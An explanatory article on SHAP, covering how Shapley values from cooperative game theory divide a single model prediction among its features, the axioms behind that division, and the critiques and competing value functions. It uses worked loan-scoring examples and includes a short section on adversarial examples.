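# SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations): how it explains individual predictions, and its limits

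## Explaining one prediction after a model has been trained

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It takes one output, such as the credit score a bank's model gives an applicant, and divides it among the model's inputs. Each input gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. SHAP calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Lundberg and Lee named the method and gave it its present form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

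### A model as a function

A trained model is a function that takes in values, called features, and returns a number, called the model's output or prediction. Training fits the function to past examples, after which it stays fixed. Anyone who can run it can find out what it returns for any combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has.

Take an invented lender that looks at three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of payments the applicant has missed. Its model is

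score = 30 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 10 × missed payments

and the lender grants a loan at 40 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two missed payments scores 30 + 20 − 15 − 20 = 15, and gets no loan. (A model that sorts inputs into classes fits the same picture. It returns one number per class, usually a probability, and an explanation deals with one of those numbers at a time.)

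*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a creditor in the United States that turns down an applicant must send a notice stating the "principal reasons", a duty dating from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The notice concerns one application, so telling the applicant that income matters more than debt across all the lender's customers would not help. Income may have had little effect on this particular decision.

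Researchers call an explanation of one prediction local and a description of the model's overall behaviour global. Local explanations are often easier to produce. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016) pointed out that a linear model has one list of coefficients that holds for every input, while a complex model has no such summary. A complex model's behaviour on a single input is simpler to describe than its overall behaviour.

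### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The lender's model is simple enough that explaining its predictions hardly requires a special method. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and 0.5 missed payments, which puts the average score at 45. Multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average gives the following contributions.

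| Feature | This applicant | Average | Coefficient | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | +0.5 | −10 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −1 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −10 | −15 |

The contributions come to −30, which is the whole distance from 45 down to 15, and missed payments account for half of it.

The lender might then switch to a model that adds up the answers of 2,000 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. (Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper explains a model of that size, which predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.) This model has no coefficient for income. The effect of an extra thousand dollars on the score may depend on the applicant's debt, and the debt may matter only after a missed payment. There are too many trees to read, but the lender can leave the model alone and produce a separate account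 of its output, called a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods change the inputs and summarise how the output responds, without looking inside the model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, counts flexibility as their biggest strength, because the lender can replace the model next year and keep the same kind of explanation.

Some researchers think lenders should not be in this position. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model arrives at them. In Rudin's example, a model that predicts re-arrest may use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with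 both, a second model that uses race could mimic the first one's predictions fairly well, and someone who took it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Rudin adds that a black box is often no more accurate than a simple model. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use for bail and parole, takes more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

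The argument about accuracy is strongest for data like the lender's, a table of a few meaningful columns. Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision. The argument about faithfulness applies to how SHAP divides a prediction among the features. The SHAP values add up to the prediction exactly, but three numbers cannot record everything that 2,000 trees do with three features. *Methods Overview* raises a similar concern. It describes attributions as a kind of model on top of the model and expresses doubt that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

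The two approaches overlap. The table above came from reading a simple model directly, but the same chapter notes that in a linear regression, subtracting a feature's average effect from its effect on one prediction gives that feature's Shapley value.

### Additive attributions and LIME

The table also has the form that SHAP gives to every explanation. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, an additive attribution is a small model g that stands in for the large one near a single input:

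g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is a switch for feature i. It stands at 1 when the feature has its actual value and at 0 when the feature counts as absent. The number φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, its share of the prediction, and φ₀ is what remains when every switch is off. For the rejected applicant,

g(z′) = 45 − 10z′₁ − 5z′₂ − 15z′₃.

When all three switches are on, g returns the actual score of 15. When only the first is on, it returns 35, the expected score of someone when the lender knows only that their income is 40.

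Those in-between values are also correct for the linear model, but generally not for the trees. Three switches have eight settings, and a complex model can respond differently to each, while g has only four numbers. With 20 features, g has 21 numbers for 1,048,576 settings. An additive attribution is therefore a compressed description of the model, and any method that produces one needs a rule for which settings to match most closely.

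*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) a year before SHAP. To explain why a classifier put a text in a certain class, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It gives each copy a weight that falls quickly with distance from the original. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, keeping the weighted squared error small and giving coefficients to only a limited number of words. Those coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The linear model only needs to fit near the original input, but if the classifier is highly nonlinear even there, no linear model will describe it well. The kind of change LIME makes to the input also limits what it can explain. If a model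 labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the sepia tone is the reason.

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that such a list of words can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. Their classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on texts it had not seen in training. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are irrelevant words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

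### Where SHAP came from

Before SHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used game theory to explain individual predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their opening example is a passenger on the Titanic. About 32% of the passengers survived, but a simple probabilistic model gave this one a 67% chance of survival. Being a woman raised her predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. A little algebra is enough to split that model's prediction into these contributions, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a method that would do this for any classifier.

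The general methods of the time hid one feature, averaged the model's output over that feature's possible values, and recorded the change. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed with a small example how this fails. Suppose the lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house, and an applicant has both. Hiding either feature alone doesn't change the approval, because the other is enough to qualify. Both features therefore get a contribution of zero, which leaves the approval unexplained.

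Their remedy was to consider every subset of the features, so that the guarantor also counts when the lender knows nothing about the house. If all four combinations are equally likely, the chance of approval is 3/4 before the lender knows either feature. Knowing both raises it to 1, and each feature gets half of the difference, or 1/8. In work published in 2009, they retrained the classifier on each subset, but the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. In the 2010 paper, they estimated the contributions from random samples without retraining. They also proved that the contributions are Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

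*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) presented a single method for explaining both classifications and predicted quantities, and tested the explanations on 122 computer science students. The students inferred what a model did from a few examples, then forecast its output for new cases with pencil and paper. Their forecasts were better when they could see each feature's contribution. The models had only three features each, so the task was simpler than a loan officer's decision about whether to trust a bank's model.

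Lundberg and Lee presented their 2016 paper as an extension of this work. Their 2017 paper renamed the result SHAP and pointed out that six existing methods, though justified in quite different ways, all produce explanations of the additive form. Three of them (Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence) already used the Shapley value. The others were LIME and two methods that assign contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Lundberg and Lee then listed three properties that an attribution ought to have, including that the numbers add up to the prediction, and showed that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only the Shapley values have all three. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, dates the approach's wide adoption to that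 paper and its accompanying Python library. In credit, one of the fields that adopted SHAP, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) recommends it for finding the factors, such as a low credit score, that most influenced the rejection of an application.

Attribution methods that share a common form can still explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a chart of attributions means little until its maker states those assumptions.

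### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs. Then they moved every value in that direction by a step corresponding to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The two pictures look the same to a person, but according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

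Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε × m × n. With a shift of 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 150,000 inputs, the output moves by 10.5, although each input contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the definition has to include the word "deliberately".

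An attacker has much less room to manipulate the lender's three-feature model. An applicant who gets a better score by paying off a debt hasn't attacked the model, since the facts have changed and the new score may well be right. Models that use tables of data can still be attacked, though. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes financial applications among the targets in its survey of such attacks. It calls defending against adversarial examples a well-known challenge, with a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

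If SHAP can divide a prediction among pixels, perhaps it can show that a network relies on the wrong ones, or that someone has tampered with a picture. Whether it can depends on what SHAP values are, which raises three questions. The first is what a SHAP value measures, given that somebody has to decide what the model returns when a feature is absent. The second is what a reader may infer from it about the decision. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked participants a version of this question. They saw a chart of feature contributions for Alex, an applicant whom an AI system had turned down with a score of 31, and had to judge whether the chart alone held enough information to rank the features or to choose an action, such as waiting longer after the last credit application. The third question is whether SHAP values help anyone find, catch or repair a model's weakness to adversarial inputs.

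## The Shapley value and the division of a prediction

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns an amount v(S) to every coalition S. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the empty coalition has a value of zero. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

### Averaging over orders

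Lundberg and Lee describe three men who win money together. Each man answers some questions, and the highest of their three scores is the group's profit in dollars. A gets five questions right, B gets four and C gets none, so the profit is $5. Paying each man what he could have won alone would cost $9. If each were instead paid what the group would lose without him, the total would be only $1, because the group would still win $4 without A and $5 without B or C.

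In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining that the men arrive one at a time. Each man's share is the amount he adds to the profit when he arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
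| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 5, so the averages do too. In symbols, if Pᵢ(π) stands for the players who arrive before player i in the order π, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders π of [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))].

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

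The table repeats itself, because A's contribution depends on who is already there and not on the order in which they came. A shorter calculation goes through the coalitions instead:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players who come after i. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each one-player coalition has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other players has weight 1/3. A's weighted contributions add up to 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3, as before.

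Lundberg and Lee's other example is a sickness score, which is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with one of them and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, if fever is counted first, it raises the score by 5 and cough then lowers it by 3. If cough is counted first, it raises the score by 5 and fever lowers it by 3. Each symptom's share is the average of its two effects, (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the shares add up to the score of 2. Neither symptom changes the score by 1 in either order. Each would also get a share of 1 if it raised the score by exactly 1 in both orders.

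### From a game to a prediction

To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the players. A coalition's worth is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known. The empty coalition is no longer worth zero, because a lender that knows nothing about an applicant still expects the average score of 45. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that subtracting the empty coalition's worth from every coalition's worth does not change the marginal contributions. The Shapley values therefore divide the difference between the prediction and the base value, which is SHAP's term for the average output.

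Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show why a linear model like the lender's needs no averaging over orders. If the features are independent, learning a feature's value shifts the expected output by the feature's coefficient times the value's distance from the feature's average, whatever else is known. Income takes 10 points off the rejected applicant's score in every order, so its average contribution is −10. The order matters when features interact, as fever and cough do, or when one feature carries information about another.

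### The axioms

There are other ways to divide the $5. The argument for Shapley's division rests on axioms, usually four, which are conditions that any acceptable division should meet.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share. Fever and cough are such a pair.
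- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, like C.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, coalition by coalition, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

(Shapley himself needed only three. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom covered dummies as well, by requiring any coalition that accounts for the whole game to receive the whole amount.)

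Lundberg and Lee replace this list with three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency with the base value added back, so the attributions and the base value must add up to the prediction. Missingness gives an attribution of zero to any feature that the input lacks, such as a word that doesn't occur in a text. It has no effect on a loan application with every box filled in. Missingness is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses the word "missingness" for that axiom.

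Consistency compares two models. If the lender updates its model and a guarantor adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the guarantor's attribution must not fall. This condition already existed in game theory, where Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, called it strong monotonicity. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works out when a version of consistency limited to the features present in the input is equivalent to strong monotonicity. For the two to be equivalent, the explanation must depend only on the game that a model gives rise to.

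Lundberg and Lee's theorem needs symmetry as a separate premise, but their list of properties omits it. They cite Young's theorem, which includes symmetry, and state that it is redundant in their setting. One counterexample is a rule that always adds the features in alphabetical order and gives each one its marginal contribution in that order alone. The rule satisfies all three listed properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, features that the input lacks can get zero, and a feature that adds more to every coalition never gets less. Yet it gives the cough +5 and the fever −3, which is not Shapley's division. Requiring symmetry rules this out and leaves only Shapley's division. The requirement is easy to accept, since hardly anyone would defend an explanation that depends on alphabetical order.

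### Why only one division meets them

Sarpong and Commey give the standard proof that only one rule satisfies the four axioms. It begins with very simple games, in which the players earn an amount c if every member of a particular coalition T is present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to c, so each member of T must get c divided by the number of members in T.

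Every game is a sum of such simple games in exactly one way. Each coalition's amount is its worth minus the amounts for all the smaller coalitions inside it, so the calculation starts with single players and works upwards. In the sickness example, fever alone and cough alone each have an amount of 5, so the pair's amount is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. By additivity, a player's share of the whole game is the sum of its shares of the simple games. Fever gets 5 from its own game, nothing from the cough's game and half of −8 from the pair's, for a total of 1. The men's profit breaks up into 5 for A, 4 for B and −4 for the two together, so A gets 5 − 2 = 3.

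Anyone who thinks that 1 is the wrong number for fever must therefore reject one of the premises, or object to the game itself.

*Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) notes that Shapley at first stated as an axiom that the value depends only on what each coalition is worth, a premise so basic that most lists of the axioms omit it. It is still an assumption, since two businesses can earn the same amounts in quite different ways. For SHAP, it means that two models get identical attributions if they return the same output for every input, even if one is a short formula and the other is 2,000 trees. An explanation built on this premise can describe how the output depends on the features but not the steps the model took to compute it, which was part of Rudin's complaint.

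### Symmetry, efficiency and the choice of players

Kumar and colleagues accept the theorem but question whether its premises suit explanations. One of their objections concerns what counts as a player. Suppose that learning only about an applicant's missed payments lowers the expected score by 20, learning only the income lowers it by 16, and learning both lowers it by 24. The Shapley values are then −14 for missed payments and −10 for income. Suppose next that the lender stores income twice, per year and per month, and that the value function treats knowing either figure as knowing both. Missed payments then get −12, and each income column gets −6. The model returns the same scores for every real applicant, but missed payments' share of the total falls from 58% to 50%.

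The axioms treat the three columns as three players, although the lender has learned only two facts. Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues, which weakens symmetry and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the monthly figure follows from the yearly one, it gets zero, because it always comes after the yearly one and adds nothing. But missed payments come first in only one of the three remaining orders, so they still get −12, and the yearly figure gets the other −12. The duplicate column therefore still changes the division. The remedy also requires someone to know which features cause which, and Kumar and colleagues regard the method's sensitivity to that knowledge as a serious limitation. The example is better evidence for examining the choice of features than for rejecting symmetry, since the lender could avoid the problem by merging the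 two columns before running SHAP.

Kumar and colleagues base their doubts about efficiency on how people explain things to each other. People usually select a cause and leave out the rest, whereas an efficient division has to distribute everything. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Lipton prefers the temperature as the explanation, because the wings would not have grown without it but would have grown without either one of the mutations.

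In this example, let long wings be worth 1 and normal wings 0. We can then compare the Shapley value with three rules that each give up one axiom. The Banzhaf value takes a plain average over coalitions instead of over orders. Kumar and colleagues mention a rule that divides the total equally among all players who are not dummies. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an older rule, the egalitarian least core. Among the divisions that add up to the total, this rule looks for those that minimise the largest amount by which any coalition's shares fall short of its worth. If several tie, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squared shares.

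| Rule | Temperature | Each mutation | Total | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | efficiency |
| Equal split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | additivity |
| Egalitarian least core | 1 | 0 | 1 | additivity |

The Shapley value puts the temperature first by a factor of four, so the disagreement with Lipton is about whether the mutations should get any credit. Giving up efficiency doesn't help, as the Banzhaf value still gives each mutation a quarter, and its numbers no longer add up to the quantity they are meant to explain. Li and colleagues note that efficiency is often considered unnecessary when only the ranking matters, and that rules without it have often done better in practical tests. But a lender that wants to account for all 30 points between an applicant and the average needs efficiency. The rule that gives Lipton's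 answer keeps efficiency but gives up additivity.

### Why should additivity bind an explanation?

Additivity is the axiom with the least obvious justification. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. An applicant who wants to understand one decision by one model is not adding games together. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, states that the axiom has "no operational role" there because no games are being added.

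Without additivity, however, the equal split is permissible, and it would give the rejected applicant −10 each for income, debt and missed payments. The coefficients and the applicant's values would make no difference, as long as none of the three contributions was zero. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for meaningful attributions in an additive model, but they object that it has no comparable benefit for other models. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its expected output stays at zero until all of them are known, so each feature gets an equal share of the prediction. With two features whose values are 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each feature gets 50.

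That example is a narrower objection than it seems, because it counts only against using Shapley values to judge which changes matter most. Both features are indispensable to the output, just as the fever and the cough are interchangeable in the sickness score, so dividing the credit equally is at least defensible. The equal division is useless to someone who wants to know which feature to change, because raising the first by 1 would add 100 to the output and raising the second by 1 would add only 1. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that their objection applies when readers use the numbers this way, and it holds there whatever one thinks of additivity.

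Another reply to the complaint that nobody adds games is that some models are sums. The score from 2,000 trees is the sum of the trees' outputs, and additivity guarantees that adding up the explanations of the individual trees gives the explanation of the whole. For other models, *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they are applied only to games formed by adding and subtracting its own subgames, in which only some of the players can contribute. Justifying an applicant's explanation therefore doesn't require adding games from unrelated models.

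Young's theorem is the best defence of the Shapley value because it does not assume additivity. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, and additivity follows from these. The proof relies mainly on the fact that if a player makes the same marginal contributions in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's share must be the same in both. A difficult game can therefore be replaced with an easier one.

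A's share can be found without adding two games together. C adds nothing and can be left out. In the real game, A is worth 5 alone and adds 1 after B. In a second, invented game, A is worth 5, B is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1. A still adds 5 alone and 1 after B, so his share must be the same in both games. B adds 0 alone and takes away 4 after A, just as he would in a third game where each man is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth −4. The men are interchangeable in the third game, so each gets −2. B therefore also gets −2 in the second game. The total there is 1, so A gets 3, which must also be his share of the real profit.

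(Young's 1982 proof covers only games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. The three men don't qualify, as A and B are worth 9 apart and 5 together, but the same kind of argument works when all games are allowed. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives another proof, which also covers several narrower classes of games.)

The Shapley value can also be derived from other sets of axioms. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) mentions that a single condition, called balanced contributions, can replace the dummy axiom, symmetry and linearity. It requires that A's departure change B's share by the same amount as B's departure changes A's. In the profit example, A gets 3 with B present and would get 5 without B, while B gets 2 with A present and would get 4 without A, so each one's departure would raise the other's share by 2. According to *ESENSC* (2026), efficiency, the dummy axiom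 and a condition on the differences between two players' contributions are also sufficient, and that condition is weaker than symmetry and additivity combined. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with the requirement that no group of players can gain by manipulating the game. That requirement is well motivated when the players are firms or voters, but not when they are features such as income and debt, which have no interests to pursue.

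Strong monotonicity is easier to judge than additivity. If the lender tripled the weight on debt and changed nothing else, the equal split would move the applicant's attribution for income from −10 to about −13.3, even though income would affect the prediction exactly as before. Most people would call that a defect. The egalitarian least core must have the same kind of defect in some cases, because it is efficient and symmetric but differs from the Shapley value. Someone who sides with Lipton on the beetle therefore has to accept that a feature's share can change while its contribution to every coalition stays the same.

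Li and colleagues challenge additivity in another way, by testing rankings. They add players from the highest share to the lowest and sum the coalition's worth after every addition, so a good ranking reaches high amounts early. In a four-player example, the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each of two games but the worst possible in their sum. They also prove that, with three or more players, altering a game can change which orders are best without changing any Shapley value. The four-player games came from a random search, not from trained models, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. The Shapley value is also meant to divide a total fairly, not to find the best order in which to add players. The result is still a warning to a lender that takes its "principal reasons" from the top of a SHAP chart, because such a notice needs a ranking.

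### Unique for a given game

The axioms determine how to divide a game's payoff once each coalition's value is specified. Lundberg and Lee's theorem therefore holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", the rule that converts a set of known features into an input the model can process.

Sarpong and Commey show how much the shares depend on the value given to an absent feature. Their example model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If an absent feature counts as 0, the output is 0 unless both features are present, and each gets 1/2. If the first feature instead counts as 1 when absent, and the second still counts as 0, adding the first never changes the output, while adding the second raises it from 0 to 1. The shares are then 0 and 1. Both divisions satisfy every axiom, and the model and input are the same. The shares differ because each calculation compares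 the input with a different starting point.

Some reasonable requirements for an explanation cannot be expressed as conditions on a game. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proposes that a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, and that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it should never lower its attribution. A game contains only coalitions and amounts, without units or feature values, so Shapley's axioms alone cannot guarantee either condition. Whether an explanation meets them depends on how its maker fills in the features that a coalition leaves out.

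## What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP needs a worth for every coalition of features, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. The lender's formula, for example, cannot return a score without a debt figure. Dropping debt from the sum doesn't solve this, because it is the same as entering a debt of zero, which would raise the rejected applicant's score from 15 to 30.

Retraining the classifier on every subset of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko first did, produces many models, only one of which made the decision being explained. Some software for tree models, including the popular library XGBoost, accepts blank entries, but a blank can also affect the output. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that XGBoost's own handling of blanks made its predictions more skewed on two medical data sets. SHAP instead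 leaves the trained model unchanged and fills each gap with substitute values.

### Three value functions

Here x is the input, S is the set of known features and S̄ is the set of absent ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes three ways to define the worth of a coalition S.

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄). The absent features take their values from one reference input b, such as the average applicant.
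- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]. The absent features take their values from many background examples in turn, whatever the known values are, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over cases that share the known values.

Suppose the lender knows only that the applicant earns 40. With the average applicant as the baseline, debt is set to 10 and missed payments to 0.5, so the score is 30 + 20 − 10 − 5 = 35. The interventional version pairs the income of 40 with the debts and missed payments of every past applicant, and because the model is linear, the average is again 35. But if applicants who earn 40 have an average debt of 12 and an average of 0.8 missed payments, the conditional version gives 30 + 20 − 12 − 8 = 30. Learning the income then lowers the expected score by 15 instead of 10, because a low income is also evidence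 of more debt and more missed payments.

Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional value functions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Each has several names. *shapr* (2025), which describes the software package of that name, calls the interventional version "marginal", and other authors call the conditional one "observational". According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package mainly computes interventional values, while shapr computes conditional ones.

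### Two features that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the disagreement with a simple example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, with half the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have the following worth.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
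|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Interventional SHAP sets x₂ to 1 and still draws x₁ from all the cases, so the output averages 1/2. Conditional SHAP uses only the cases where x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ is also 1, so the output averages 1. The attributions must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Interventional SHAP gives all of it to x₁ and nothing to x₂. In conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4 on average.

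If the model is instead f = x₂, its output is the same as before for both inputs that ever occur, so no test on real data could distinguish the two models. Conditional SHAP still assigns 1/4 to each feature. Interventional SHAP now assigns 0 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, the reverse of its values for the first model.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. The model f = 1001x₁ − 1000x₂ also returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), but its interventional attributions are 500.5 and −500. These attributions correctly describe how the formula responds to inputs such as (1, 0). Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning they rarely or never occur in real data, and training puts little or no constraint on what a model returns for them.

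Features in practice are rarely exact copies, but some can be calculated exactly from others. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two independent features and a third that is their product. If SHAP keeps the first two and draws the third from other cases, the third will almost never equal the product. Similarly, if the lender added a column for the ratio of debt to income, interventional SHAP would have the model score applicants whose ratio contradicts their own debt and income. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that a model can match the true function on all real data and still get very different SHAP values from it, only because the two differ on other inputs.

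### Copying a feature

Conditional SHAP ignores off-distribution inputs, but its results depend on which features the user lists. The last section showed that storing an applicant's income twice reduces the share of the score attributed to missed payments. Kumar and colleagues give a general formula for such duplicates, but the shift can also go the other way, as a small case shows.

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let the model be f = A·B. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 1/4 when neither bit is known, 1/2 when one is known and 1 when both are. A adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and 1/2 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375. B has the same value.

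Suppose we next add a column C that always equals B. In conditional SHAP, knowing B or C is then as good as knowing both. A comes before both B and C in a third of the orders, where it adds 1/4. In the other two thirds, A comes after at least one of them and adds 1/2. A's attribution therefore rises to 1/12 + 4/12 = 0.417. B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, which is less than B had before C was added.

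A's share rises because A is worth more once B is known, and a copy of B makes it more likely that B's information is added before A. In the lender's case, missed payments mattered less once income was known, so duplicating income reduced their share. The applicant and the scores stayed the same in both cases. Kumar and colleagues observe that somebody therefore has to decide which features are redundant, and that it isn't obvious how to do so when two features are only partly related.

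Interventional SHAP avoids this problem if the model ignores the copy, since A and B still get 0.375 each and C gets 0. A also stays at 0.375 if the model averages B and C before multiplying by A. But if the model multiplies all three columns, A falls to 0.333, although the three models give the same predictions on every real case.

### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula. To estimate the values, they assumed that the features were independent, which turns the formula into the interventional one. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out to fix this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argued that features are very rarely independent in practice, and that assuming independence can give badly wrong explanations even for a linear model.

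The argument for the conditional expectation is that a coalition's worth should be the prediction that someone would expect if they knew only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the best such guess in the sense that it minimises the average squared error. Someone who knows only that an applicant earns 40 should expect a score of 30, and an explanation that starts from 35 leaves out something they know.

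Janzing and colleagues replied later the same year that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish between a fact about a person and the number that someone enters into the program. A low income may go along with debt in the world, but typing a lower income into the form does not change the debt field. To find out what an input does, one should set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning, which writes do(X = x) for setting a variable by hand, this gives

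E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)],

which is the interventional value function. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know how income and debt affect each other in real life. The only causal fact it needs is that the program's inputs determine its output.

Both teams reported experiments in which their own version was more accurate, but these don't settle the dispute, because each team measured accuracy against the quantity its own version estimates. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error against the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, which is exactly the interventional answer. Aas and colleagues measured how close each method came to the conditional values, which they took as the true ones.

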